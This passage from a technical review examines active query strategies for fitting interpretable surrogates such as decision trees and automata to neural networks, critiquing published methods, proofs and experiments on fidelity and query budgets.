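With a threshold of 0.1, AID would mark the first patient and not the second, although only the second lowers fidelity. A user who cares about matching classes could instead mark the records where the surrogate and the network predict different classes, and leave the rest of the method unchanged.

The marks also come from records that the surrogate has already been fitted to. A flexible surrogate may match the network on all of them, leaving the classifier no disagreements to learn from, even if the surrogate is often wrong elsewhere. Marking each new batch before refitting the surrogate would give a less biased estimate of its errors.

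AID's surrogate is rather flexible. For each disease, it selects a limited number of features (20 out of 1,000 medical codes in the hospital study) and combines them in a logistic regression. Before that, a small neural network weights the features separately for each patient. A doctor can read the 20 codes and their weights for one patient, but not the calculation that produced the weights. As Hoang and colleagues define it, this calculation uses a square matrix with one row and one column per feature, so 1,000 codes require a million numbers, compared with about 273,000 weights in the network they imitated (two hidden layers of 256 and 64 units, and 11 outputs). The surrogate is therefore only partly readable, and results for it may not hold for a small decision tree.

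### What the experiments compared

Hoang and colleagues tested AID on three artificial tasks and on MIMIC-III, a collection of 46,433 hospital records, from which the network predicted death and ten diseases. The black boxes were all neural networks. Each method could query 500 inputs on the artificial tasks and 2,500 on the hospital data. Fidelity on the test cases was as follows:

| Method | Fusion Feature | XOR | Nonlinear Additive | MIMIC-III |
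|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.495 | 0.509 | 0.487 | 0.554 |
| L2X | 0.531 | 0.521 | 0.627 | 0.926 |
| SHAP | 0.636 | 0.601 | 0.707 | not reported |
| ANCHOR | 0.727 | 0.517 | 0.706 | not reported |
| AID | 0.892 | 0.658 | 0.851 | 0.929 |

AID's lead on Fusion Feature is large and clear. On XOR, where the class depends on whether two features have the same sign, AID led SHAP by 0.057, but its results had a standard deviation of 0.141, so the lead may be due to chance. The 0.003 difference on the hospital data is far smaller than either method's standard deviation.

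The hospital figures are also less impressive than they look. LIME ranked patients hardly better than chance, with a precision-recall area of 0.203. A random ranking's area is close to the share of positive cases, so only about a fifth of the true answers were "yes". A surrogate that always answered "no" might therefore agree with the network most of the time, but Hoang and colleagues don't report that baseline.

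More importantly, the table doesn't compare query rules. The other four methods explain single predictions. When a method had no model for the whole data set, Hoang and colleagues classified each test case using the explanation of the closest case. Unsurprisingly, a LIME explanation of one patient does badly on another. AID fits one surrogate to the whole population, so it would probably have beaten these methods even if it had chosen its queries at random.

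A separate experiment on the hospital data does compare AID with random queries, using the same surrogate and the same budgets of up to 5,000 records. AID did better and gave steadier results than random selection for the six outcomes shown, and its overall lead grew with the budget. This is the right comparison for judging the rule, but the measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the disease above one who doesn't. It uses true diagnoses, not the network's answers, and depends only on the ranking. If a surrogate halved all the network's probabilities, its ROC-AUC would be identical to the network's, but a patient with a probability of 0.6 would drop to 0.3 and change class. The experiment is encouraging evidence that AID's queries carried more useful information than random ones, but it doesn't measure how much fidelity they added.

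### Does the theorem show that AID needs fewer queries?

Hoang and colleagues also offer a proof. Let γ be the smallest difference between the network's two class probabilities on any input, ε the surrogate's remaining error on the queried inputs, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Their theorems promise, for both random and active queries, that the two models disagree on at most a share

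(ε/3)(1 + 1/γ²)

of inputs. Random sampling needs k queries for this and AID needs q:

k = ln(2/δ) / (2γ⁴)

q = r ln(2r/δ) / (2γ²), with r = ln[(ε/3)(1 + 1/γ²)] / ln[(ε/(3γ²))(1 + γ)]

With γ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, k is about 18,400. For AID, r is 1.085 and q is about 205, so it appears to need ninety times fewer queries.

However, the guarantee at these values is only that the models disagree on at most 33.7% of inputs. A fidelity of 66% would satisfy it. An intermediate step of the proof bounds the disagreement after any number k of random queries by

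(ε/(3γ²)) · (1 + √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)))

which gives 36.5% for 205 random queries. The other 18,200 or so lower the bound by less than three percentage points. Nearly all of the apparent saving comes from asking random sampling to close that last small gap.

The number of querying rounds, r, must be a whole number, so it cannot be 1.085. Two rounds take about 438 queries, after which the proof limits disagreement to at most 13.4%. Its bound for random queries never falls below 33.3%, however many are made. If the proof is sound, this is a better argument for AID than the ninetyfold saving, because each round would shrink the remaining disagreement to about a third of its size.

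That shrinking depends on the disagreement regions being nested. The theorem assumes that once the models agree closely enough on an input, they will still do so after later queries. Suppose that, in the leaf where 2% of patients are on the drug, the first forty queries included one of them. The leaf then holds 39 low-risk labels and one high-risk label. AID now directs sixty queries to patients on the drug, and the network classifies all of them as high risk. If the tree has already used all its leaves and keeps the same splits, the leaf has a majority of 61 to 39 for high risk. It becomes right about the 2% and wrong about the other 98%, which it previously got right. Giving the sixty labels less weight, to reflect how rare these patients are, would prevent this, but the leaf would then keep predicting low risk for patients on the drug, and no further query could correct that error.

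The smallest gap, γ, is a problem even with a surrogate of unlimited size. If the features are continuous and the network's probabilities change smoothly, the two class probabilities are equal somewhere between a low-risk patient and a high-risk one, so γ is zero and both query counts are infinite. Yes-or-no features such as medical codes have no values in between, so γ can stay above zero, but it may be very small. At γ = 0.01, the query count rises to 184 million for random sampling and about 18,700 for AID, and ε has to fall to 0.0001 just to keep the guarantee at a third.

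The conditions on the error ε are also hard to meet. ε is the sum of the squared errors over all queries, measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A total of 0.01 over 205 queries means a typical error of 0.007, or about 0.002 in probability near the boundary. A small tree can rarely be that precise, because it gives every patient in a leaf the same probability. The simplified bound also requires ε to be no larger than the smallest class probability the network returns, so with ε = 0.01 the network may never give any class a probability above 99%.

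Even when these conditions hold, the proof has gaps:

- It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average over a random sample strays from the true average. The inequality applies to a surrogate chosen before the sample is drawn, but here the surrogate is fitted to that sample. One that simply memorised the 205 answers would have no error on them and could be wrong everywhere else.
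- It claims that the two models predict the same class whenever their divergence is at most γ². The second patient in the divergence table is a counterexample. The network's probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 differ by 0.1, so γ² is 0.01, and the divergence is only 0.007, yet the classes differ. A threshold of γ²/2 would be safe, but it doubles the bound to 67%.
- It adds the squared log-odds error to the network's log-odds where it should add the error itself. An error of 0.1 has a square of 0.01, so this step understates how far the surrogate can be off. Replacing ε by its square root turns the guarantee of 33.7% into one of 337%, which says nothing.

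The hospital experiment suggests that AID works fairly well in practice, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a particular saving over random queries.

### Counterexamples from a second model of the network

Another way to predict disagreement is to build a second imitation of the network by a different method and query the inputs on which it and the surrogate differ. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) does this for recurrent networks that accept or reject a sequence of symbols. The surrogate is a finite automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows. It starts in one state, follows an arrow for each symbol it reads, and accepts the sequence if it ends in an accepting state.

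The surrogate comes from L\*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987. L\* asks for the labels of individual sequences until it has enough to draw a complete automaton. It then asks whether the automaton is correct and, if not, for a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly. A network can answer the first kind of question but not the second, so Weiss and colleagues search for counterexamples as follows:

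1. Group the network's hidden states (the numbers it carries from one symbol to the next) into a few clusters, and treat each cluster as a state of a second automaton.
2. Trace sequences through both automata at once until they conflict.
3. Give the network the sequences on which they conflict.
4. If the L\* automaton is wrong about one of them, return that sequence to L\* as a counterexample. If the second automaton is wrong, split the cluster responsible.
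5. Repeat until the automata agree or time runs out.

Suppose the network checks whether brackets are balanced, and both "(" and "((" lead to the same cluster. The second automaton must then treat them alike whatever follows. If the L\* automaton accepts "()" and rejects "(()", the two automata must differ on at least one of these strings. The network's answer for that string shows which automaton is wrong, so every query of this kind corrects one of them. The members of a committee of trees, by contrast, all learn from the same labels and can easily make the same mistakes. The second automaton uses the network's hidden states, so it can expose errors that the labels don't, but the method doesn't work if the network returns only its answers.

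Weiss and colleagues tested this on two networks trained to recognise balanced brackets mixed with the 26 letters. They compared it with L\* using random sequences to look for counterexamples, and gave each method 400 seconds:

| Network | Search for counterexamples | Agreement with the network | Deepest nesting learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Second automaton | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random sequences | 87.12% | 2 |
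| LSTM | Second automaton | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random sequences | 94.19% | 3 |

GRU and LSTM are two common kinds of recurrent network. For the GRU, the search with the second automaton found ten counterexamples, each in under 11 seconds, while random sampling found two. L\* typically learned one more level of nesting from each counterexample. Random sequences rarely contain deep nesting. With 28 symbols, a random six-symbol sequence is "((()))" about once in 480 million draws.

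This is a large gain in fidelity over random sampling, with real networks as the oracles. However, the two methods were given the same amount of time, not the same number of queries. The gain also depends on the test sequences, which came from the networks' training data and were mostly balanced. On uniformly random sequences, the automaton that tracks only two levels would almost always agree with the network, which is why random sampling found so few of its errors.

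Agreement between the two automata can also be misleading. Weiss and colleagues extracted automata from 54 networks trained on random languages and recovered the intended language in 36 cases. In one of the remaining cases, both automata converged to the same two-state diagram, which matched the network poorly. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with more clusters when this happens.

Counterexamples can also expose faults in the network. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training and 2,000 test sequences, but the search soon showed that it accepted the invalid address "25.net". The extracted automaton still failed as a surrogate, as it had grown to 134 states and did little better than chance on the training sequences.

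That growth is a problem when the surrogate must be readable. L\* has no capacity limit and adds states until it accounts for every counterexample. *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers* (Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, 2023) describes a method that won a model-extraction competition. It looks for counterexamples by testing sequences, without access to hidden states. For one network, an 18-state automaton had an error rate of 0.0002% on the competition's validation set. A stronger search still found many counterexamples, and including them made the automaton much larger. For another network, going from 200 to 7,708 states reduced the error rate from 0.12% to 0.075%. Searching for contradictions will usually turn up more of them, but most may involve sequences that rarely occur.

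The methods in both studies suit networks whose behaviour a small automaton can describe. The same is true of *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), which applies the approach to transformers trained on simple formal languages and often recovers the intended automaton. Muškardin and colleagues found no meaningful structure in one competition network, and running the algorithm longer did not make its automaton more accurate. For tree surrogates on tabular data, an equivalent of the second automaton would have to come from the network's hidden layers or from a larger surrogate fitted to the same labels, though the larger surrogate could be wrong on the same inputs as the small one.

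### Generators trained to find disagreement

If both models are neural networks, an algorithm can construct contradictions directly by following gradients. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, used this to train a small image network, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher, without any real images. A third network, the generator, turns random numbers into images. Each round has two stages:

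1. Change the generator's weights by one small step that increases the divergence between teacher and student on its images.
2. Hold the images fixed and change the student's weights by ten small steps that reduce the divergence.

In a small demonstration with three classes, the artificial points moved along decision boundaries where the student matched the teacher poorly, then moved away once the student's boundaries aligned with the teacher's, which ALPA's points can't do.

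On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the student reached an accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 81.3% for a student trained on the teacher's outputs for 200 real images per class. The teacher scored 94.7%. Micaelli and Storkey don't report fidelity, but they measure how well the models match near the boundary. They take a real image that both models put in the same class, change it step by step until the student puts it in another, and compare the two models' probabilities for the new class along the way. The average difference was 0.22 for their student and 0.68 for one trained on real images in the usual way. On photographs of house numbers, the differences were 0.09 and 0.64. Closer agreement near the boundary doesn't seem to guarantee higher accuracy, since their student scored 94.1% on house numbers, compared with 95.9% for ordinary training on all the real images.

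The generator mostly produced images that the student was unsure about. The student's top class had an average probability of about 0.3, compared with about 0.8 for the teacher's. Micaelli and Storkey also tried rewarding the generator for images on which the student was confidently wrong, but this made the student less accurate. They suspect the extra reward upset the balance between generator and student.

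The method works poorly if the student is a decision tree. A tree's output is constant within a leaf, so its gradient is zero there and undefined at the splits, and the generator can follow only the teacher's gradient. Suppose a leaf gives high risk a probability of 0.6 and the generator starts from a patient to whom the network gives 0.7. The divergence rises with the network's probability, so the generator moves towards patients with a probability near 1, where the divergence is 0.51 but both models predict high risk. The same leaf may also contain patients to whom the network gives a probability near 0, where the two models contradict each other and the divergence is up to 0.92. To reach them, the generator would first have to pass through 0.6, where the divergence is zero.

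Training the student also fails, because a tree has no weights to adjust in small steps. The algorithm would have to rebuild the tree each round, and the new tree may split the data quite differently, so what the generator had learned about the old tree's errors would no longer apply.

If the network returns only its outputs, the teacher's gradient is also missing. Estimating it by changing one feature at a time takes one query per feature plus one for the starting point, or 3,073 for a single CIFAR-10 image. Even with gradients, the method uses many labels. It ran for 80,000 rounds on CIFAR-10, which would be eight million images at 100 per round. Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, object that earlier methods for imitating a black box without its data need so many queries that they cost a lot of money and require a lot of computation.

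Without gradients, one could still search by changing a patient's record at random, keeping the changes that increase the divergence, and stopping at a contradiction. But measuring the divergence of each changed record requires the network's label, so finding one contradiction after fifty attempts takes fifty queries. The surrogate can learn from all fifty labels, but most would be for slight variations of one patient's record.

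## When the surrogate is too simple for the network

Finding an input on which the surrogate contradicts the network helps only if the surrogate can change its answer there without getting other inputs wrong, and a surrogate small enough to read often can't. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, warn that a surrogate too simple to approximate a black box over the whole input space cannot reliably explain its general behaviour. Active sampling also keeps querying inputs where the surrogate can't correct its errors, so the labelled inputs no longer resemble the distribution P over which fidelity is defined.

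An example with one feature shows both. Inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The network returns class 1 from 0.2 to 0.3 and from 0.6 to 1, and class 0 elsewhere. The surrogate predicts class 1 above a single threshold and class 0 below it. If the threshold is 0.6, the surrogate is wrong only between 0.2 and 0.3, so its fidelity is 0.9, the highest any threshold can reach. If the threshold is 0.2, it is wrong between 0.3 and 0.6, and its fidelity is 0.7.

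This surrogate is a decision tree with two leaves. A third leaf would not help, because the network's answer changes three times and a tree with three leaves can change its answer only twice. A fourth leaf raises the best possible fidelity to 1. A slightly larger tree may therefore be no more faithful, even when one more leaf would remove all the error.

The disagreement of any surrogate has two parts:

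1 − fidelity = (1 − best possible fidelity) + (best possible fidelity − fidelity)

For the threshold at 0.2, this is 0.3 = 0.1 + 0.2. Better queries can reduce only the second term, and badly chosen ones can increase it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a similar distinction between misspecification, where even the best allowed explanation fits poorly, and estimation error.

### Boundary queries that leave a tie

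Suppose a boundary rule works perfectly and places queries just below and just above each of the three points where the network's answer changes:

| Input | Network | Threshold at 0.6 | Threshold at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 0.29 | 1 | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0.59 | 0 | 0 | 1 (wrong) |
| 0.61 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both thresholds are wrong on a third of the sample, although one has a fidelity of 0.9 and the other 0.7. Querying more points in the same places does not break the tie, since each threshold would still be wrong on 200 of 600 points. Both also have a Gini impurity of 0.40, the measure of how mixed the classes are that CART normally uses to choose a split.

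The positions of the six points contain the missing information, that one wrong stretch is three times as long as the other. But the fitting algorithm counts errors and ignores the distance between points. Such ties may be one reason ALPA's boundary points tended to make small trees less accurate in PRELIM.

### Errors that keep attracting queries

A rule that queries inputs where the surrogate contradicts the network can do more damage than a tie, because it can make the fit choose the worse threshold. Suppose we start with 100 random labels in the expected proportions, with 10 between 0.2 and 0.3 and 30 between 0.3 and 0.6. The threshold at 0.6 makes 10 errors and the one at 0.2 makes 30, so the fit correctly chooses 0.6. The rule then queries inputs between 0.2 and 0.3, where the surrogate is wrong. After 21 more labels, the threshold at 0.6 makes 31 errors and the one at 0.2 still makes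 30, so the fit switches to 0.2 and fidelity drops from 0.9 to 0.7.

The surrogate's errors now lie between 0.3 and 0.6, so the rule queries there. Two labels later, the count is 32 to 31 and the fit switches back. From then on, the fit switches after every second query, however large the budget. The final fidelity depends on when the budget runs out and averages 0.8. With 100 random queries instead, the fit would have the wrong threshold in fewer than one in a thousand runs.

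Querying the most mixed leaf is less harmful here. With the threshold at 0.6, a sixth of the inputs in the lower leaf have class 1 and the upper leaf is pure, so every query goes to the lower leaf. If the rule draws inputs at random within that leaf, the two wrong stretches keep their natural ratio of one to three and the threshold stays at 0.6. The rule wastes most of its queries but doesn't make the surrogate worse.

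Repeated contradictions in one region, even after many labels there, suggest that the surrogate is too simple to match the network. A user can then allow a larger tree, or keep the small one and note that it is wrong between 0.2 and 0.3.

### Weighting labels by their chance of selection

If a rule selects its queries at random with known probabilities, weights can undo the distortion. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, take candidates from P one at a time. The learner queries candidate xₜ with probability pₜ, which may depend on all earlier labels, and gives the label a weight of 1/pₜ. A label with a one in ten chance of selection thus stands for ten candidates. Applied to fidelity, their estimator is

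estimated disagreement of S = (1/T) Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) · 1[S(xₜ) ≠ f(xₜ)]

Here T is the number of candidates, queried or not. Qₜ is 1 if the learner queried candidate t and 0 otherwise. The last factor is 1 if the surrogate and the network differ and 0 otherwise. Since Qₜ equals 1 with probability pₜ, the average of Qₜ/pₜ is 1, and the estimate for any fixed surrogate is correct on average.

Suppose the current threshold is 0.6 and the rule suspects contradictions between 0.2 and 0.3. It queries every candidate there and one in ten elsewhere. For 1,000 candidates, the expected numbers are:

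| Region | Candidates | Query probability | Labels | Weight of each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.1 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 |

Without weights, the threshold at 0.6 is wrong on 100 of the 190 labels and the threshold at 0.2 is wrong on 30, so the fit would choose 0.2, the worse threshold. With weights, the estimated disagreement is 100/1,000 = 0.1 for the threshold at 0.6 and (30 × 10)/1,000 = 0.3 for the threshold at 0.2, which are the true values.

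Now suppose the rule queries only inside the suspect interval. All 100 labels are class 1, and the threshold at 0.2 classifies them all correctly, so its weighted disagreement is zero, although the true value is 0.3. Weighting cannot correct this, because all the threshold's errors lie where the query probability is zero and the learner has no labels. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, prove that, in general, the estimate falls short on average by exactly the part of the error that lies in the region the rule never queries.

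Many query rules, including EAGLE's, have this flaw because they take only the highest-scoring candidates in each round, which gives the others no chance of selection in that round. The random draw in BayesLIME's focused sampling avoids the flaw.

Pool-based sampling needs a different weight because each query removes an input from the pool and changes the probabilities of the rest. For the mth of M queries from a pool of N inputs, Farquhar and colleagues derive

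vₘ = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

where qₘ is the probability with which the rule picked that input. If the rule picks uniformly, every weight is 1. For the first of 100 queries from a pool of 1,000, an input that was five times as likely as under a uniform draw gets a weight of 0.28, and one that was a fifth as likely gets 4.6.

A tree algorithm can use such weights by summing them in each leaf instead of counting labels. For algorithms that can't, Beygelzimer and colleagues use rejection sampling, which keeps each label with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, this would keep all the labels with weight 10 and a tenth of those with weight 1, leaving 100 labels in the same proportions as P. The learner would have used 190 queries to get the equivalent of an ordinary random sample of 100.

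Whether weights improve the fitted model depends on its capacity. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, weights improved a straight line fitted to curved data but slightly worsened Bayesian neural networks trained to classify images. They argue that a flexible model overfits, and that training on unusually hard points partly offsets this. A straight line can barely overfit, so the sampling bias outweighs the overfitting. A tree with eight leaves is probably closer to the straight line in how little it overfits, which suggests that readable surrogates need the weights more than large models do.

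### Mixing in random queries

A rule can avoid zero probabilities by making some of its queries at random. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if every candidate has at least a fixed probability p_min of selection, the weighted fit converges to the best model in the class, even if no model in the class matches the labels perfectly. A surrogate's fidelity therefore approaches the best value its capacity limit allows. The guarantee requires at most 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary learning, or 200 times as many for p_min = 0.1.

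The weighted estimate usually loses far less precision than that bound allows, but it does lose some. In the example with 190 labels, the estimate for the threshold at 0.2 depends on about 30 labels, each with a weight of ten, so chance affects it strongly. The 190 labels distinguish the two thresholds about as well as 118 random labels would. If the rule queries only one in a hundred candidates outside the suspect interval, it yields an average of three labels between 0.3 and 0.6, each with a weight of 100. In 5% of runs it yields none, and the worse threshold again looks perfect.

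Random queries can also help without weights. Take a budget of 120 and divide it between random queries and boundary queries spread evenly over both sides of the three changes. The boundary queries cancel out, as in the six-point table, so the random ones decide between the thresholds. If the boundary queries locate the change at 0.6 exactly and the fit breaks ties at random, the results are:

| Random queries | Boundary queries | Chance of choosing 0.2 | Expected fidelity |
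|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 50% | 0.800 |
| 30 | 90 | 3.6% | 0.893 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.5% | 0.899 |
| 120 | 0 | about 0.01% | 0.896 |

An even split between boundary and random queries beats random sampling by 0.3 percentage points, but a mix with only a quarter random queries doesn't match it. Boundary queries help little here because 120 random queries already place the threshold within about 0.004 of the best position on average. Choosing the wrong threshold loses 20 points. The table doesn't count the queries needed to find the boundaries.

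This mixture works without weights only because the boundary queries happen to cancel each other out. If the rule placed all 90 targeted queries between 0.2 and 0.3, they would outweigh the 30 random ones.

Weights fix that, but they can leave the targeted queries with almost no influence on the fit. Farquhar and colleagues suggest adapting any deterministic rule by picking uniformly at random with probability ε and following the rule otherwise. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the rule makes 100 queries from a pool of 1,000. By their formula, a targeted label gets an average weight of about 0.05 and a random one about 9.5, so the ten or so random labels carry roughly 95% of the total weight. A rule that spreads its probabilities more evenly, as focused sampling does, loses much less of its labels' influence.

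In *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, van Tulder and Loog (2022) constructed a data set with two dense clusters surrounded by a sparse ring of points with the opposite labels. The learner occasionally selected a point from the ring and gave it a large weight, which made a classifier with a curved boundary less accurate. With 500 candidates, the classifier's error was 4.2%, compared with 2.8% for random sampling. On real data sets, removing the weights sometimes improved the results and sometimes worsened them.

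Beygelzimer and colleagues tested a committee version that is close to the surrogate setting. They trained ten trees on resamples of the first tenth of the data, then queried each further candidate with a probability between 0.1 and 1, depending on how much the trees disagreed. They used rejection sampling to remove the weights and trained a final tree. On five standard data sets, the learner queried 40% to 82% of the labels. The final tree's error was within one percentage point of that of a tree trained on all the labels on four data sets, and 3.1 points lower on the fifth, which had only 230 test cases. The labels were recorded classes, not a network's outputs. They also didn't compare the method with a random sample of the same size, which might have done as well.

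Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove a limit on how many labels any query rule can save. Let η be the disagreement of the best allowed surrogate with the network, ε the extra disagreement we accept, and d the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of surrogates is. Random sampling needs at most on the order of dη/ε² labels. For some distributions, any active method needs at least on the order of dη²/ε², so it reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of about 1/η, ignoring constants. That is a factor of ten if the best surrogate disagrees with the network on 10% of inputs and a factor of four if it disagrees on 25%. Bisection can save far more because it assumes that some allowed surrogate matches the network exactly (η = 0).

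The proof uses partly random labels, and a network's labels are not random. But when a leaf of a small tree contains inputs with different labels, the mixture has much the same effect as randomness, so the limit is probably relevant to surrogates.

### Using one model's queries to train another

When a committee or a support vector machine chooses queries for a tree, the labelled examples suit the model that chose them and may not suit the tree. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) recounts that Settles warned of this in a 2009 survey of active learning.

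Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2019), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether text data chosen by one model is useful for training another. They had a support vector machine and two kinds of neural network each choose training examples from four collections of sentences and documents, then trained every model on every selection. Actively chosen data beat random data of the same size in 60.9% of comparisons when a model was trained on its own selection, but in only 37.5% when it was trained on another model's. In a separate task, finding names in text, actively chosen data consistently beat random data, whichever model had chosen it.

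Lowell and colleagues came closest to training a surrogate when they used neural networks to choose data for a simpler support vector machine. In the published accuracies, data chosen by a single network's uncertainty beat random data in 9 of 16 such comparisons, while data chosen by a committee of ten networks did so in only 4 of 16. Most differences were small, but on customer reviews one committee's selection gave the support vector machine an accuracy of 65.7%, against 73.6% with random data. The experiments didn't include trees, and the labels came from people rather than the network.

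Later results are more favourable. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers*, moved chosen data between three pre-trained language models and averaged performance over budgets of up to 1,500 labels. Of 72 combinations, 40 were significantly better than random sampling, 17 were significantly worse, and 15 showed no clear difference. Leaving out the first 500 labels changed these numbers to 56, 5 and 11. Over the full range of budgets, choosing by entropy alone was worse than random in 11 of 24 cases, while BADGE, which also favours varied queries, was worse in only two.

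These results are only mildly reassuring for surrogates. The three language models are all large and similar in design, so the study doesn't test whether data selected using a powerful model works for training a very limited one. A surrogate's labelling budget may also be smaller than 500 labels, the range in which Jelenić and colleagues found most of the failures.

The two-interval example shows how a more capable model can choose a worse sample. Suppose a tree with four leaves chooses the queries and the surrogate is again a single threshold. The tree can match the network exactly, so it only has to locate the changes at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and it queries both sides of each. The two thresholds tie on that sample. Reversing the roles also fails, because a single threshold fitted near 0.6 would query around 0.6, and a four-leaf tree trained on those labels could easily miss the interval from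 0.2 to 0.3.

van Tulder and Loog demonstrated the second failure with four clusters on a line, two large ones in the middle and a tiny one at each end. A linear classifier chose the data, mostly from the middle. A more flexible classifier trained on that selection did worse than with random data, especially at small sample sizes, because it saw too few points from the tiny clusters.

They also derive two conditions that are necessary to guarantee that chosen data will do as well as random data on every problem. The choosing model must be able to represent everything the final model can, and the final model must be able to represent the choosing model's best solution. A linear support vector machine fails the first condition when it chooses for a tree, because it can't represent a boundary made of steps. A support vector machine with a flexible curved boundary or a committee of large trees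 fails the second whenever it matches the network better than a small tree could. A committee whose members have the same leaf limit as the final tree meets both conditions, but they aren't sufficient, and such a committee is as prone as the tree itself to keep choosing points where it makes errors it can't correct.

If a condition isn't met, the guarantee no longer holds, but the selection may still work well. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, trees built from examples selected with a support vector machine were almost as faithful as those built from examples selected with a committee.

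Once the choosing model matches the network closely, it can label a large random sample from P without further queries, and the surrogate can learn from those labels instead of from the queried inputs. In the example, the four-leaf tree could label 100,000 random inputs, and the surrogate's single threshold would then be very close to 0.6. The choosing model's errors carry over to a limited extent. If it disagrees with the network on 1% of inputs, the surrogate's fidelity to the network is within one percentage point of its fidelity to the choosing model.

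### Measuring fidelity on a separate random sample

Agreement on the queried labels can greatly understate fidelity. In the weighting example, the threshold at 0.6 agrees with the network on only 90 of the 190 labels, or 47%, although its fidelity is 0.9. Weights correct for how the rule selected the labels, but the surrogate has also been fitted to those labels, so it will tend to match them better than new ones. Farquhar and colleagues treat this overfitting as a separate bias that their weights do not remove.

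An unbiased estimate therefore needs a fresh random sample from P, separate even from the test sample that decides when to stop. Lowell and colleagues point out that collecting a large random sample to check an active method defeats the method's purpose when labels are expensive. This objection mostly disappears when a fast network supplies the labels.

If the surrogate agrees with the network on 950 of 1,000 such inputs, the usual 95% confidence interval is

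0.95 ± 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000) = 0.95 ± 0.0135

or 93.6% to 96.4%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for shares close to 0 or 1, runs from 93.5% to 96.2%. Halving the width takes about 4,000 inputs.

When a sample is used to choose the best of several surrogates, the winner's score on that sample overestimates its fidelity. If 20 surrogates all have a true fidelity of 95% and their errors are independent, the best of them will score about 96.3% on 1,000 inputs. Real surrogates of the same network tend to share errors, which reduces the effect, but measuring the winner's fidelity still requires a fresh sample.

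Comparisons between two surrogates are more precise if both are tested on the same inputs. Suppose that, on 1,000 shared inputs, one surrogate agrees with the network on 95% and the other on 94%. If only the first agrees on 2% of the inputs and only the second on 1%, the standard error of the difference is 0.55 percentage points. It would be 1.02 points if each surrogate had its own sample of 1,000. Even with shared inputs, the one-point difference is less than two standard errors.

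Weighted sampling can also reduce the number of queries needed for the test itself. Farquhar and colleagues recommend it for evaluation, where the model is already fixed and overfitting is no longer a concern. Suppose a user tests the threshold at 0.6 with 1,000 new candidates, again querying all of those between 0.2 and 0.3 and one in ten of the rest. These roughly 190 queries give a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, the same as 1,000 random queries, because they include every error among the candidates. This only helps if the user guesses correctly where the errors lie. The errors of the threshold at 0.2 lie outside that range, so the same scheme gives a standard error of 5.4 points, compared with 3.3 for 190 random queries.

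## Fidelity gains over random and training-set sampling at equal query budgets

Testing a surrogate on a separate random sample measures its fidelity, but not how much the query rule contributed to it. Measuring that contribution requires a second surrogate, fitted in the same way to queries chosen by a simpler method. Much of the evidence comes from security research on model extraction, in which an attacker copies a secret model by paying for its answers. The copy (the "student") is usually another network, which the attacker wants to use rather than interpret. But several of these studies count queries carefully and measure fidelity.

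### What a fair comparison keeps fixed

A difference in fidelity is due to the query rule only if both surrogates have

- the same number of queries, including any that score candidates, tune the surrogate or decide when to stop
- the same capacity limit and fitting algorithm
- the same pool of candidates, or the same distribution for synthetic ones
- the same kind of answer from the network, either classes or probabilities
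- the same test inputs, drawn from P independently of both sets of queries.

Published comparisons often fail at least one of these conditions. PRELIM, for example, gave some generators about a hundred times as many points as it gave ALPA's generator.

The choice of test inputs can greatly affect measured agreement. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured agreement both on test data and on inputs drawn uniformly from the input space. One copy of a spam-detecting decision tree agreed with the original on 100% of the uniform inputs but on only 87.2% of the test data.

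A saving in queries is also hard to interpret if the copy made with fewer queries is less accurate. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, copied support vector machines with curved boundaries and report needing 5 to 224 times fewer queries than an earlier active method. On a data set of mushrooms, their method used 1,001 queries and reached 94.5% test accuracy, while the earlier method used 11,301 and reached 98.5%. Accuracy was also about three to four points lower on two of the other three data sets. Part of the saving on those three data sets may come from stopping earlier. Only on the Adult income data did the new method use fewer queries and reach a higher accuracy.

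Training-set sampling is hard to compare at equal budgets because the size of the training set fixes its budget. Suppose a hospital trained its network on 5,000 patients. An active rule that chooses among the same patients can save queries, but once it has labelled all 5,000, its surrogate is identical to the baseline's. A rule that adds 5,000 synthetic patients uses 10,000 queries, so it should be compared with the training set plus 5,000 random synthetic patients. Model-extraction studies rarely include training-set sampling because the attacker is assumed not to have the training data, although someone auditing their own network usually does.

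### Points of fidelity and queries saved

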